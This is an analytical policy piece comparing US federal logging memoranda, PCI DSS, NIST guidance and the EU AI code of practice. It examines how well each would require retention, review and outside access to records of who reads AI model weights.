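Most readers add the two periods together. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023), for example, describes the memorandum's requirement as at least 30 months. The best support for this reading comes from the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which sets schedules for how long agencies keep records before destroying them. Nextgov's *NARA to Publish First Update to Cybersecurity Records Rules Since 2014* (2023) reports that NARA's new schedule set 30 months for cybersecurity event logs and 72 hours for packet capture, with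 longer storage allowed for business use.

That schedule may still bind agencies even though M-21-31 is no longer in effect. M-26-14 says that keeping logs for the new minimum period does not excuse an agency from its records schedules. If the 2023 schedule still applies as written, an agency that deletes its event logs after 12 months complies with M-26-14 but violates the schedule. FedScoop, a federal technology news site, has described M-26-14 as reducing the minimum retention burden, but in that case the reduction would have little practical effect.

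An agency could argue that the 30-month retention period lapsed with the memorandum. NARA's question-and-answer page *Federal Records Management* ties both new items in the schedule to M-21-31. For packet capture, NARA's *Transmittal No. 33 General Records Schedule 3.2* cites the memorandum as the legal authority. A cautious agency lawyer would probably want NARA to settle the question before the agency deleted any records.

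Private developers are not subject to such a schedule. But if a developer claims to follow "the federal retention period," an outside reviewer should ask whether it means 12 months or 30.

### Six months or three under M-26-14

M-26-14 also disagrees with itself. Its baseline in Appendix B requires logs to be searchable for at least six months. Appendix C contains the maturity model, where the row on data retention has different figures:

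| Level | Searchable | Retrievable | Deadline for agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No period given | 6 months | December 18, 2026 |
| 2 | No period given | 12 months | February 16, 2027 |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | July 6, 2027 |
| 4 | 6 months | 12 months | None |

An agency with three months of searchable logs could therefore report on time that it had reached Level 3 for retention, even though the baseline requires twice as much. Only Level 4, which has no deadline, matches the baseline.

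The two appendices would be consistent if the baseline is the obligation and the levels only measure progress toward it. Six months would then be the real requirement, which fits Vought's instruction that each agency's logging plan must provide for the minimum requirements. But it would be odd to call a system "Advanced" when it still falls short of the minimum. A simpler explanation is that nobody checked one appendix against the other.

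CISA's Logging Reference Architecture does not seem to have resolved this. Help Net Security, describing the architecture, gives the federal baseline as six months searchable and one year retrievable, and mentions no correction to Level 3. Vought told CISA to recommend retention practices that go beyond the minimum, but CISA can't change the definition of Level 3 because OMB set it in its memorandum.

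An analyst investigating a copy made 100 days ago could search for the account's other reads immediately if six months of logs were searchable. If only three months were, somebody would have to restore the data first.

### What survives until someone discovers the copy

Security companies publish figures for dwell time, the time an intruder stays in a system before anyone notices. Vought writes that automation and AI can help attackers keep their access undetected for a substantial period, but gives no figure. SolarWinds, for example, sent out tampered updates from March 2020 and the breach became public that December, so investigators needed logs about nine months old. Under the M-26-14 baseline, those logs would be retrievable but no longer searchable.

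Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and detection, is a poor guide to how long a developer should keep weight-access records. Average dwell times include only intrusions that someone eventually detected. A thief may need only 14 minutes on a fast connection to copy the weights and can then leave for good. The retention period should instead reflect the time between the copying and the discovery of the copy, which could be years.

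The table shows how each rule applies after delays of 100, 393 and 700 days, which are test values, not measured averages. "Gone" means the rule would have allowed the organization to delete the entry by then.

| Rule | After 100 days | After 393 days | After 700 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31, most logs | Active | Cold | Cold |
| M-21-31, Google Cloud logs | Active | Cold | Cold, with about a month left |
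| M-21-31, full packet capture | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1 | Kept, but perhaps not immediately available | Gone | Gone |
| M-26-14, baseline | Searchable | Gone | Gone |
| M-26-14, Level 3 | Retrievable | Gone | Gone |
| SP 800-92, high-impact sample | Gone at 3 months, kept at 12 | Gone | Gone |

Only M-21-31 requires records to be kept past the first year. If its total retention period is 18 months rather than 30, the log entry would still exist after 393 days but would be gone well before day 700.

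Keeping records for a year makes more sense for payment cards, where fraudulent charges often reveal a theft within months, than for model weights, which a thief can use in private.

The table also makes the 12-month rules look better than they are, because it treats the theft as a single event. An intruder might break in and wait 60 days before copying a checkpoint. If the developer discovers the copying 330 days later, a 12-month log still includes the read but not the break-in, which happened 390 days before the discovery. Activity (j) in M-26-14 requires logs that can show how an attacker first got in, and a year of data may not be enough for that.

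A 12-month log is more likely to miss part of a slow theft. Under RAND's example monthly quotas, 50 accounts could together send out 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, the 525-gigabyte four-bit version of the model would take ten and a half months to leave the network. If the developer noticed 100 days after the last transfer, the earliest transfers would be almost 14 months old, and the log would be missing about the first 90 gigabytes. Investigators would find records of about 435 gigabytes and might wrongly conclude that the thief had only part of the model.

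### Storage costs for weight reads and for everything else

OMB's complaint about the cost of keeping logs was about whole agencies. A hypothetical example shows how much of it applies to weights. It assumes that 10,000 servers each read 1,000 weight files a day and that each log entry takes up one kilobyte. The number of files per server is ten times the earlier estimate, to make the test harder.

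The servers would generate 10 million entries, or 10 gigabytes, a day. Over 30 months (about 913 days), the log would grow to roughly 9.1 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full 30-month log would cost about $183 a month.

Now assume that the developer logs all activity on the same servers, including every process, file access and network connection, and that each server produces 100 entries a second. A busy server could produce far more. For the packet-capture row, also assume that each server handles an average of 10 gigabits of traffic a second.

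| What the developer logs | Data per day | Kept for | Total stored | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reads | 10 GB | 12 months | 3.7 TB | $73 |
| Weight reads | 10 GB | 30 months | 9.1 TB | $183 |
| All activity | 86 TB | 12 months | 32 PB | $630,000 |
| All activity | 86 TB | 30 months | 79 PB | $1.6 million |
| Full packet capture | 1,080 PB | 72 hours | 3,240 PB | $65 million |

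Cutting retention from 30 months to 12 would save almost $950,000 a month on the log of all activity, but only about $110 a month on the log of weight reads. OMB had a reasonable case for keeping the log of all activity for less time. It would be hard to make the same case for the log of weight reads at a company that runs 10,000 AI servers.

Tools that index logs for quick searching cost much more than plain storage, and somebody has to maintain them. But even at 50 times the assumed price, records of 30 months of weight reads would cost around $9,000 a month. A developer could keep the entire log searchable rather than choose between six months and three.

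A log of reads often isn't enough by itself. Copying from memory or through management controllers, as in the previous examples, leaves its traces, if any, in the much larger log of all activity. NIST says some organizations compromise by keeping nearly everything for a short time in case they need it. A developer could log all activity on the machines that load weights, keep those logs for a few months, and then delete most of them.

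It could also automatically copy ten minutes of a machine's activity into long-term storage whenever a person or an AI agent reads weights on that machine. At 100 entries a second, each extract would be 60 megabytes. With 500 such reads a day, the extracts would add 30 gigabytes a day, or about 27 terabytes over 30 months, at a cost of roughly $550 a month. They would preserve the commands and connections around an ordinary download, but a theft from memory would not trigger an extract because it involves no read.

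Packet capture, which copies all the data crossing a network, also risks creating another copy of the weights. M-21-31 calls for captured traffic in decrypted form, so if a server loads a model over the network, the capture will contain the model. The developer would need to guard this copy like any other. Recording only the addresses and volume of each connection is safer and takes up much less space.

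### When the clock should start

All of these minimum periods run from the event or from the creation of the log entry, so the record of a read of the weights can be deleted while the model is still in use. A checkpoint that a researcher copied in October 2026 might stay in commercial service until October 2029, but even under the 30-month rule, the record of that copy could be deleted in April 2029.

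Federal records practice has a precedent for starting the retention period later than the day a record is created. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 3.2* (2023) includes user identification records for systems that are "highly sensitive and potentially vulnerable." The department keeps these for six years after a password changes or a user's account ends. If somebody holds an account for five years and never changes the password, the department keeps the earliest records for eleven years.

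The trigger for the retention period would need to change for weights. Regular password changes would make the period work much like an ordinary one that starts at the logged event, and an employee's departure doesn't make the models they read any less valuable. The trigger does suit records of accounts and permissions. To understand a read, an investigator often has to know who gave the account permission, possibly years earlier, so these records should last at least as long as the records of any read that depended on them.

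NARA explains that under the federal schedule, agencies themselves decide which systems need this special accountability. The same discretion would weaken a rule for developers, since a company could avoid the longer retention period by not classifying its model as sensitive.

Another approach is to keep records for as long as they are useful. Open Security Architecture's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, an unofficial copy of a NIST security control, advises organizations to retain audit records until they no longer need them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes, such as subpoenas and law enforcement requests. This is sensible for an organization protecting itself, but it gives an outside reviewer very little to enforce because the developer decides when the need has ended.

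A retention rule tied to the end of a model's useful life has the same difficulty unless it defines that end. There are several candidates:

- The developer withdraws the model from service. This date is public for commercial models, but a stolen copy works just as well the day after.
- Models of equal ability become freely available. This comes closest to the point at which theft stops mattering, but experts could argue about it for years.
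- The developer deletes its last copy, including compressed and fine-tuned versions. A reviewer can check this against the log of deletions, provided that the developer has kept track of derived copies.

Deletion is the most workable of the three. It also covers intermediate checkpoints that the developer never released, which have no withdrawal date. The developer could keep the records for a fixed period after deletion. Six years would be a reasonable starting figure, though it comes from the federal schedule, not from evidence about stolen models. That period wouldn't be unusual, since Tech Jacks Solutions' *IT Log and Record Retention Requirements*, a compliance guide, gives six years for audit logs that involve health data. The guide also advises organizations subject to several rules to apply the strictest.

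Some developers may never delete a model and would then have to keep its records forever, but storing them would cost little. At the rate assumed above, a model in service for two years would generate about 7.3 terabytes of read entries, which would cost about $146 a month to store. The log would barely grow after the model was withdrawn, because servers would stop loading the model.

Privacy is a better objection, because the entries show which employees worked on which models and at what hours, and a company shouldn't hold that information indefinitely without a reason. After 30 months, a developer could replace employees' names with codes and have someone outside the security team keep the list that matches codes to names. Investigators could still recover a name when needed. The developer would have to store the codes alongside the sealed original entries, because editing the originals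 would invalidate the hashes that protect them.

A developer could condense its records of routine reads by serving programs as they age. After 30 months, it might replace the 1,000 entries from each ordinary load with a single record of the server, the model, the time and the total bytes, which would shrink a day's log from 10 gigabytes to about 10 megabytes. Records of reads by people and agents should stay complete, as should those of any automated read that didn't match the usual pattern. The saving is so small that a developer might prefer to keep all the records in full.

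Whatever retention period a developer chooses, it needs a way to suspend deletion. NIST says a logging policy should cover log preservation requests, such as a legal order not to alter or destroy particular records, and explain how to mark, store and protect those records. For model weights, a suspected theft should be enough to suspend deletion, without a court order. The suspension should cover network and machine logs as well as records of reads, because the network and machine logs have the shortest retention periods and would otherwise be deleted first.

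## Compliance tiers and what organizations achieved under them

Few organizations meet every provision of a logging rule at once, and the four documents treat partial compliance differently. M-21-31 placed whole agencies in one of four tiers, and M-26-14 gives each information system a level from 0 to 4. Under PCI DSS, a company either complies or doesn't, and NIST's guide has no grades.

People outside a developer may see only the grade. They need to know how much logging can be missing at that grade, and whether the missing logs could include records of access to the weights.

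### The four tiers of M-21-31

Young called the lowest tier EL0, "not effective." Each of the other three included everything in the tier below it.

| Tier | Log types by criticality | Main additions | Central access | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EL1, basic | Level 0 | Minimum fields, time standard, integrity protection, plans for automated response and for monitoring user behavior | Each component of the agency gathers its own logs | August 27, 2022 |
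| EL2, intermediate | Levels 0 to 2 | Published log formats, readable records of encrypted traffic | The agency's top SOC can see levels 0 and 1 | February 27, 2023 |
| EL3, advanced | All levels | Working automated response, behavior monitoring and container monitoring | The top SOC can see everything | August 27, 2023 |

To reach a tier, an agency had to meet its requirements in every component, such as each bureau of a department. A department missing one type of level 0 log in one bureau stayed at EL0. Suppose a department has 20 bureaus and each must keep 30 types of level 0 log, or 600 in all. If the department had a 99 percent chance of meeting each of these requirements, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all would be about 0.2 percent.

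Young assigned EL0 to agencies that failed to keep their level 0 logs in an acceptable format for the required time. An agency that kept all of those logs but never set up central collection would fit neither that definition nor the one for EL1, though it presumably counted as EL0.

A developer could reach EL1 without keeping any container logs.

### The lowest of five elements

Under M-26-14, a system gets a level for each of five elements, and its overall level is the lowest of the five. The table shows an example for a hypothetical system.

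| Element | What the system has | Level | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility | 96% of assets in a central inventory, updated daily | 4 | Already at the top |
| Collection coverage | Required logs from 85% of inventoried assets | 2 | 90% |
| Collection operations | Alerts on 72% of baseline requirements, tuned routinely | 3 | 95%, with tuning by advanced techniques such as machine learning |
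| Data retention | 6 months searchable, 12 retrievable | 4 | Already at the top |
| Log management | Encryption at rest only | 2 | Encryption in transit and regular hashing |

The overall result is Level 2, because the lowest of the five scores sets the grade. Averaging them would give Level 3. To reach that level, the system's owner would have to improve both of the weak elements. Collecting logs from every machine wouldn't raise the grade if the logs still crossed the network unencrypted. Grading by the lowest score is sensible for weight logging, because long retention can't make up for reads that nobody recorded.

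The coverage requirements are looser than they look because Vought measures log coverage against the inventory, which can be incomplete. Multiplying the minimum inventory coverage by the minimum log coverage gives the share of all assets whose logs an agency must have.

| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with logs | Resulting share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
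| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | 90% |

At Level 1, nearly two-thirds of a system's assets could have no logs. The inventory percentage is also hard to calculate accurately, because the total must include assets the agency hasn't found.

Coverage also depends on the agency's choices, because it counts only the logs that the agency's logging plan requires. A developer could leave cached checkpoints out of its plan and still score Level 4 on coverage, unless an assessor objected that the minimum baseline calls for identifying which items people accessed.

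The alert threshold has a similar weakness. Activity (k) in the baseline calls for automated alerts on all ten other activities, yet Level 3 requires alerts on only 70 percent of the baseline. Vought doesn't explain how to calculate that percentage. If the ten activities count equally, three of them could have no alerts at Level 3, and access to items could be one of them.

Agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one weak system no longer lowers the whole agency's rating. If AI developers reported the same way, the percentages could hide weak logging on the systems that store model weights. A developer with 100 systems could truthfully report 98 percent of them at Level 3 while its checkpoint storage was one of the other two.

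### Pass or fail under PCI DSS

PCI DSS has no tiers. An assessor marks each requirement as in place, not in place or not applicable, and a single "not in place" normally makes the company non-compliant.

A company can meet most PCI DSS requirements in two ways. Under the defined approach, the company follows the requirement as written and the assessor runs the tests printed beside it. Under the customized approach, added in version 4.0, the company designs its own control to meet the requirement's stated objective. It has to document the control, analyze the risk and produce evidence that the control works, and the assessor has to devise suitable tests. Companies that assess themselves with the PCI Security Standards Council's questionnaire can't use this approach.

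The customized approach would suit a developer with unusual storage or hardware. Requirement 10.2.1 is meant to produce a record of all activities affecting the protected data. For weights in memory, a developer might meet that aim with signed statements from the hardware about which software it started, plus a log of every program that inspected another's memory. A limit on outgoing bandwidth wouldn't be enough alone, because it slows a thief down without recording who the thief was. However, the result depends heavily on the assessor, who would need to understand the developer's systems well enough to design a fair test.

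The pass mark is also stricter than the way it is checked, since assessors may test only a sample of similar machines. A random sample of 50 out of 10,000 servers would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one without logging if 500 lacked it, but a 0.5 percent chance if only one did.

### Ninety-five percent of 10,000 servers

A developer with 10,000 servers, all inventoried, could reach Level 4 for coverage while leaving 500 of them unlogged, and any of those 500 might hold a full copy of the weights.

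If 40 of the servers have cached the whole model and the 500 without logs are a random selection, on average two of the 40 would have no logs. The chance that all 40 have logs is about 13 percent.

Servers without logs are unlikely to be a random sample, since they tend to be very new, very old or left over from an experiment. An intruder who learns which ones they are will use them. A coverage percentage also gives every asset equal weight. If the inventory lists the checkpoint storage service as one of 10,001 items, leaving it unlogged lowers coverage by about 0.01 percentage points.

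Logging 95 percent of machines is a reasonable target for catching ordinary intrusions. Someone who breaks into an agency usually moves from machine to machine, and if they touch 20, at least one will almost certainly be keeping logs. But a thief who wants model weights may need only one machine, and it could be among the 5 percent without logs.

Requiring 100 percent at all times is hard to meet because logging software breaks. If each of 10,000 servers loses its logging for an average of one hour a year, about 1.1 servers on average will not be logging at any given moment. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the developer would fail roughly two out of three spot checks, even if it made repairs promptly.

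A better measure would be how many machines hold weights without working logs, and for how long. The developer could set the key service to unlock weights only for machines whose logging is working. If logging stopped after a machine had loaded a model, the developer could have, say, 15 minutes to restore logging or remove the weights. The grade would then depend on how often the developer missed that limit.

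### How agencies did under M-21-31

The best public record of a tiered logging rule in use is a December 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It covered 23 large civilian agencies and excluded the Defense Department, which was not subject to the requirements under review. All 23 agencies were required to reach EL3 by August 2023, but 20 missed the deadline.

| Tier in August 2023 | Agencies | Which ones |
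|---|---|---|
| EL0 | 17 | Most of the large departments, including Homeland Security, Justice, Treasury and Commerce, plus four smaller agencies |
| EL1 | 3 | General Services Administration, Social Security Administration, Agency for International Development |
| EL2 | 0 | None |
| EL3 | 3 | Agriculture, National Science Foundation, Small Business Administration |

One of the departments at EL0, Homeland Security, is the parent of CISA, which was supposed to help the other agencies assess their logging.

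For its audit from January 2022 to December 2023, GAO reviewed documents, including the agencies' own gap analyses and implementation plans, and interviewed agency officials. GAO doesn't describe testing any logs, so the tiers probably rest largely on what the agencies reported about themselves.

The count doesn't show how much logging the 17 agencies at EL0 were doing. One official told GAO that his agency was still at EL0 after completing 98 percent of the requirements for EL1, while another agency at EL0 might have completed a tenth of them.

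The audit also reports far better grades for incident response, which each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, rates on a five-point scale. For fiscal year 2022, all 23 agencies scored at least 3 and 15 scored at least 4. The Justice Department scored 5 but was at EL0 for logging in August 2023. Both grades could be fair, since the inspectors general were rating incident response as a whole, and an agency can respond well to the attacks it detects even if its logging is poor. A developer with two such grades would be tempted to publish only the better one.

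Seven agencies expected to reach EL3 between fiscal years 2024 and 2026, and ten gave no updated date. In their replies to a draft of the audit, the Environmental Protection Agency aimed for August 2024 and the Labor Department for September 2024. The Energy Department gave a date of 2028, "where technically feasible."

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), the web page for the audit, listed all 19 of the audit's recommendations on logging as still open in May 2026, including those to Labor and the Environmental Protection Agency. According to GAO, each remained open because the agency "had not provided sufficient evidence" to close it. Some agencies may have improved a lot, or even reached EL3, without satisfying the auditors. That same month, Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) still used the 2023 count to describe how agencies had done.

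Results under the payment-card rule are harder to interpret. Companies send their assessments to their banks and the card brands, usually in confidence. Assessment firms sometimes publish totals for their own clients, but those clients aren't a random sample of merchants. A company can also pass Requirement 10 on the day of the assessment and let its logging lapse a month later.

### Deadlines under M-26-14

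The new deadlines are counted from August 20, 2026, when CISA released the Logging Reference Architecture. Carahsoft's *New Federal Logging Mandate Explicitly Requires OT and IoT Visibility*, a vendor's guide to the memorandum, lists the same dates as those calculated from the memorandum's text.

| Days after release | Date | What agencies must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | November 18, 2026 | Submit a logging plan |
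| 120 | December 18, 2026 | Reach Level 1 on all five elements |
| 180 | February 16, 2027 | Reach Level 2 on all five |
| 320 | July 6, 2027 | Reach Level 3 on all five |

No deadline had passed by early October 2026, so there are no results to compare with those GAO reported. Agencies will also largely grade themselves at first. According to Help Net Security, two of the architecture's appendices are in effect free self-assessment tools.

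Vought seems to mean that every system must reach each level on time, although he asks agencies to report percentages and sets no minimum share of systems. The timetable is tight either way. Agencies had two years to reach EL3 and now have less than eleven months to reach Level 3, though many already collect far more logs than they did in 2021.

If the architecture is updated, agencies would have 60 days to reach Level 2 under the revised version and 120 days to reach Level 3. CISA must consider updates at least once a year. A developer that quotes a level should therefore give the architecture version and the assessment date.

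### Excessive demands or too little money

OMB's explanation for the shortfall is that M-21-31 demanded too much. The agencies themselves mostly told GAO that they lacked the means to comply:

- 17 agencies cited funding or other resource constraints
- 17 needed more storage
- 12 had gaps in their technology or complications with existing systems, such as old equipment
- 8 were short of staff for the logging work

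These figures come from officials explaining their own agencies' failure, and few would volunteer that logging had been a low priority. Some of the details are persuasive, though. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year, and its official estimated full compliance would take 70 terabytes a day. Keeping that volume for 30 months instead of 12 means storing 25 times as much data. Another agency estimated that reaching the tiers would take more than nine years unless it got enough extra money for contractors. A third thought it might have to triple the team that managed and analyzed the data.

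Nextgov reported in 2023 that packet capture didn't always justify its cost, because agencies had to keep the captures for 72 hours and were unlikely to detect a breach in that time.

CISA's guidance on what to do first also came late, in December 2022, almost four months after the deadline for EL1. It recommended starting with high-value systems, as Young had already suggested. But an agency that perfected logging on those systems and neglected a minor one stayed at EL0. A year after the guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services was still asking which logs CISA considered critical.

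The three agencies at EL3 are the best evidence that the requirements were achievable. The Small Business Administration and the National Science Foundation are small, but Agriculture is a large department. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that began before the memorandum, such as consolidating security operations centers. The National Science Foundation credited close work with its log-analysis vendor and a better license. These accounts suggest that preparation and spending helped.

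The two explanations overlap, because a requirement can be too much for an agency's current budget but manageable with a larger one. But after two years, 17 of 23 agencies were at the lowest tier, which is too many to blame on individual budgets alone. OMB asked for a very broad set of logs on a short timetable, then graded agencies in a way that hid partial progress. It isn't clear that paying for all of that logging would have made agencies much more secure.

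If excessive breadth was the main cause, a scheme limited to weight systems avoids most of the problem. The developer in the earlier storage example would generate 10 gigabytes of weight-read entries a day, one seven-thousandth of the 70 terabytes that the federal agency expected. That example assumed one kilobyte per entry, which is close to the size at a different agency that told GAO it collected 13 billion entries a day in almost 15 terabytes. It is fair to require a log of every read of every stored copy at that volume, even in the first tier. The risk is that later tiers would add process, network and container logs for the whole company until the scheme resembled M-21-31.

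If shortages of staff and money were the main cause, a narrow scope helps less. Storage is cheap at this scale, but somebody has to repair broken logging and investigate unusual reads, and a developer's security engineers have other work. The scheme should then set deadlines by how much labor each step takes. Turning on read logging for known storage areas mostly means changing settings and could be due within weeks. Logging memory access and management controllers requires new engineering and might reasonably take a year. A developer that can pay for 10,000 AI servers would have trouble claiming it lacked the money, so a reviewer could treat a missed deadline as a sign of the company's priorities.

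On either explanation, the first tier shouldn't include anything that takes a year to build. Otherwise a developer that had done the easier work of logging every read of its checkpoints would get the same bottom rating as one that logged none.

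## Who reviews the logs and who can demand to see them

A developer can record the 02:14 download in full, protect the log entries and keep them for years, but still miss the theft if nobody reads them. PCI DSS and both federal memoranda require someone inside the organization to watch the logs. They differ more on which outsiders may see the logs and when.

### Daily review, behavior analytics and continuous monitoring

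PCI DSS is the only one of the three that sets an interval. Under requirement 10.4.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council, a company must review four groups of logs at least once a day:

- all security events, such as alerts about suspicious activity
- logs of every system that stores, processes or transmits card data
- logs of all critical systems
- logs of systems that perform security functions, such as firewalls and sign-in servers

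Under the Council's guidance, "daily" includes weekends and holidays. For all other systems, the company chooses how often to review the logs and justifies its choice in a written risk analysis.

If the payment-card rule applied to weights instead of card data, logs from the storage service, the key service and the serving machines would all need daily review. So would logs from a researcher's workstation with a checkpoint on it, because it stores the protected data. Logs from machines that never handle weights could be reviewed less often.

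Since March 2025, companies have had to use automated tools for these reviews. The Council considers manual review difficult even for one or two systems. Requirement 10.4.3 obliges companies to address any anomalies they find but sets no deadline. The Council only suggests that companies decide in advance how to rank anomalies, whom to tell and who will investigate.

M-21-31 relied on user behavior analytics, software that learns how each account normally behaves and flags departures from that pattern. At EL3, M-21-31 required the software to detect, at minimum, stolen credentials, a compromised privileged user, improper access to assets, a compromised machine, and an attacker moving between systems. Both the agency component's security team and the agency's top-level team had to monitor the results. Only three of the 23 agencies in GAO's audit reached EL3 on time, so there is little experience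 to show how well this worked.

M-26-14 calls for continuous event monitoring but doesn't require anyone to review a particular log at a set interval. At Level 1, the lowest passing level, a system's alerts may cover "<50%" of the baseline requirements, with no minimum, and staff may consult the alerts on an ad hoc basis.

Real-time alerts and log reviews catch different thefts. A daily review that starts at 09:00 would find the 02:14 download almost seven hours late, after a 14-minute copy has finished. Only an immediate alert could interrupt the copying. But an account that takes 20 gigabytes a day may never set off an alert, while a reviewer who looks at a month of totals would see 600 gigabytes, more than the four-bit version of the whole model.

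### What a daily review of weight reads would look for

The 10,000 servers in the earlier example log a million reads a day. Nobody can review every entry, so software has to compare the entries with other records and pass the mismatches to a person.

| Check | Compare the reads with | A mismatch worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loads | The record of server starts | 10,003 loads but only 10,000 starts |
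| Reads by people and AI agents | Approved requests | A researcher downloads a checkpoint that no request mentions |
| Machine used | The list of approved serving machines | The serving program's account reads from a workstation |
| Running total of bytes | The size of the model | One account has taken half a model in 30 days |
| Key requests | Reads of the same files | Someone requests a key but reads nothing |
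| New files | The inventory of copies | A compressed version appears in an unlisted storage area |
| Changes to permissions and logging | Approved changes | Someone pauses logging for one storage area at night |
| Searches of the log itself | The reviewers' duties | An engineer looks up entries about their own account |

The last row adapts M-21-31's requirement that agencies document who viewed their log files and regularly review that documentation.

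The checks should treat each load as one event. If software wrongly flagged one entry in a thousand, a million entries a day would produce 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, about a day's work for ten people. If the software instead grouped the 100 entries from each load and wrongly flagged one load in a thousand, it would produce ten false alarms a day, which one person could review in under an hour.

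The Council recommends comparing new activity with a baseline of normal activity. This works well for serving programs, which do roughly the same thing every day, but less well for a researcher who plans a theft months ahead and gradually reads more each week, because the baseline may shift to include the heavier reading. A baseline is even harder to set for AI agents, since their work varies from task to task and may change whenever the developer upgrades the underlying model. A developer should therefore also have some fixed rules that do not adjust to past behavior, such as an alert whenever a person copies a complete checkpoint.

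PCI DSS doesn't require reviewers to be independent of the people whose access they review. On a small team, a researcher's friend might clear an alert about that researcher's access. M-21-31's use of two teams is a better model, and at least one team should have no access to the weights.

Oddly, the Council tells assessors to examine documented results for the less frequent reviews of other systems but not for the daily reviews. For those, assessors examine the written policy, observe the process and interview staff, so a company could pass after a good demonstration on the day of the visit. A rule for model weights should require a dated record of every review, listing the alerts, who reviewed them and what that person decided. An outsider could then check 20 random dates from the past year. If the developer had skipped a tenth of its daily reviews, the outsider would have an almost 90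 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

### When CISA and the FBI could ask

Under M-21-31, CISA or the FBI could ask an agency for logs at any time, even without an incident. The agency had to provide them as far as the law allowed, on a timeline that CISA or the FBI set, which could require near real-time access. M-21-31 included this duty in EL1, the lowest passing tier.

Anyone who receives a log also has to understand it, and M-21-31 partly provided for that. At EL2, agencies had to give CISA a document explaining the structure of the logs from any software they had built or commissioned. An outside reviewer of weight-access records would need the same kind of explanation, although M-21-31's further step of publishing it would be unwise for a system that protects weights.

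Vought narrowed the duty to provide logs in M-26-14. Agencies must now provide them on request after a "known or suspected compromise of one or more Federal networks." They must meet the requested timeframe "to the greatest extent practicable," which leaves room to argue about delays. The wording doesn't limit requests to the agency that suffered the breach, so CISA could arguably ask one department for logs after a break-in at another. The memorandum also doesn't specify who decides whether a suspicion is strong enough to justify a request.

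There are good reasons for requiring a suspicion first. An agency's logs contain a great deal about its employees and systems, and every additional copy is another target for intruders. Collecting them routinely would also cost CISA money. But the suspicion often comes from reading a log, especially when the logs record access to model weights.

If an outside reviewer had access to a developer's weight-access records on M-21-31's terms, the reviewer could routinely request the records of October's reads and question the download made on October 1, 2026. On M-26-14's terms, the reviewer might have to wait until the stolen copy appeared on October 29, 2027, when a 12-month log would no longer include the download.

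Routine access to records of weight reads is much easier to justify than routine access to an agency's full logs, because those records of reads are small, contain no customer data and can show codes instead of employees' names.

### Assessors and testing procedures

PCI DSS gives outsiders a more regular look at the logs. A larger merchant typically hires an assessor every year, and the Council prints the assessor's tests next to each requirement. For the retention rule in 10.5.1, the PCI Security Standards Council gives three tests:

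1. Examine the documents to check that the company has a retention policy and procedures for both the 12-month and the three-month periods.
2. Examine the settings, interview staff and examine the logs themselves to check that the history goes back at least 12 months.
3. Interview staff and observe the process to check that the latest three months are immediately available.

The second test matters most because the assessor examines the logs instead of relying on the policy. For weights, an assessor might ask to see all reads of the final checkpoint on a date 11 months ago. If the developer produced them within minutes, the assessor would know that log retention worked for that date, but not whether the entries were complete, since the developer could have left an account out of the log and kept everything else.

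A written test also narrows disputes, because a developer and a reviewer have less room to disagree over whether an entry from last November exists than over whether retention was "adequate".

One weakness of this arrangement is that the company chooses and pays the assessor, who may want to be hired again. Many companies don't use an outside assessor at all. WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months* lists four questionnaires that include this requirement and that companies fill in to assess themselves. Even an outside assessor leaves the logs with the company.

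SP 800-92 has no enforcement mechanism. NIST doesn't inspect anyone's logs, and the guide gives outsiders no right to demand them.

| Rule | Who can see the logs | When | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | CISA and the FBI | On request | Within the time that CISA or the FBI sets |
| M-26-14 | CISA and the FBI | On request, after a known or suspected compromise | Within the requested time, as far as practicable |
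| PCI DSS | An assessor, if the company doesn't assess itself | At each assessment | During the assessment |
| SP 800-92 | Nobody outside | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### The EU's code of practice

The closest thing to a rule on weight access for private developers comes from the EU, whose AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out a way to meet this and other duties. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission notes that the code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of providers.

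Appendix 4 of the Code contains several measures that bear on weight-access records:

- a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store weights
- controls on access to those devices, with alerts if anyone copies weights to a device that the company doesn't manage
- explicit authorization for each person and program with access to weights, which the company rechecks at least every six months
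- intrusion-detection tools on all networks and devices, and a security team to follow up on their alerts

The registry is better than anything in the logging rules for finding copies. A reviewer could use it to choose which storage areas to test, and it should include local caches. (The Code separately tells companies to decrypt weights only into memory that doesn't keep data after power is lost, so a cache on disk would have to stay encrypted.)

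None of these measures requires a company to record each read of the weights. The registry shows where the copies are and the six-monthly check shows who had permission to access them, but neither shows who did. The copying alert comes closest, because software has to detect a copy before it can send an alert, but a company could delete the alert the next day. An authorized researcher who copied the checkpoint to a managed company workstation would not trigger it.

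In practice, a company probably needs logs to run a registry, alerts for copying, and intrusion detection. But a signatory to the Code could keep those logs for only 30 days, with no file names, and an outside reviewer would have trouble identifying a measure it had broken.

The Code's retention rules also cover little of an access log. Signatories must keep descriptions of their models, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release. Safety mitigations fall under Commitment 5 and weight security under Commitment 6, so the ten-year rule does not clearly cover even a description of the security measures. Signatories must also keep what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, which would include a log extract from a theft investigation but not the rest of the log.

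The security commitment does last as long as the risk. According to CoP Reader, an unofficial online copy of the Code, a signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. That duration matches the best starting point for a retention period. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

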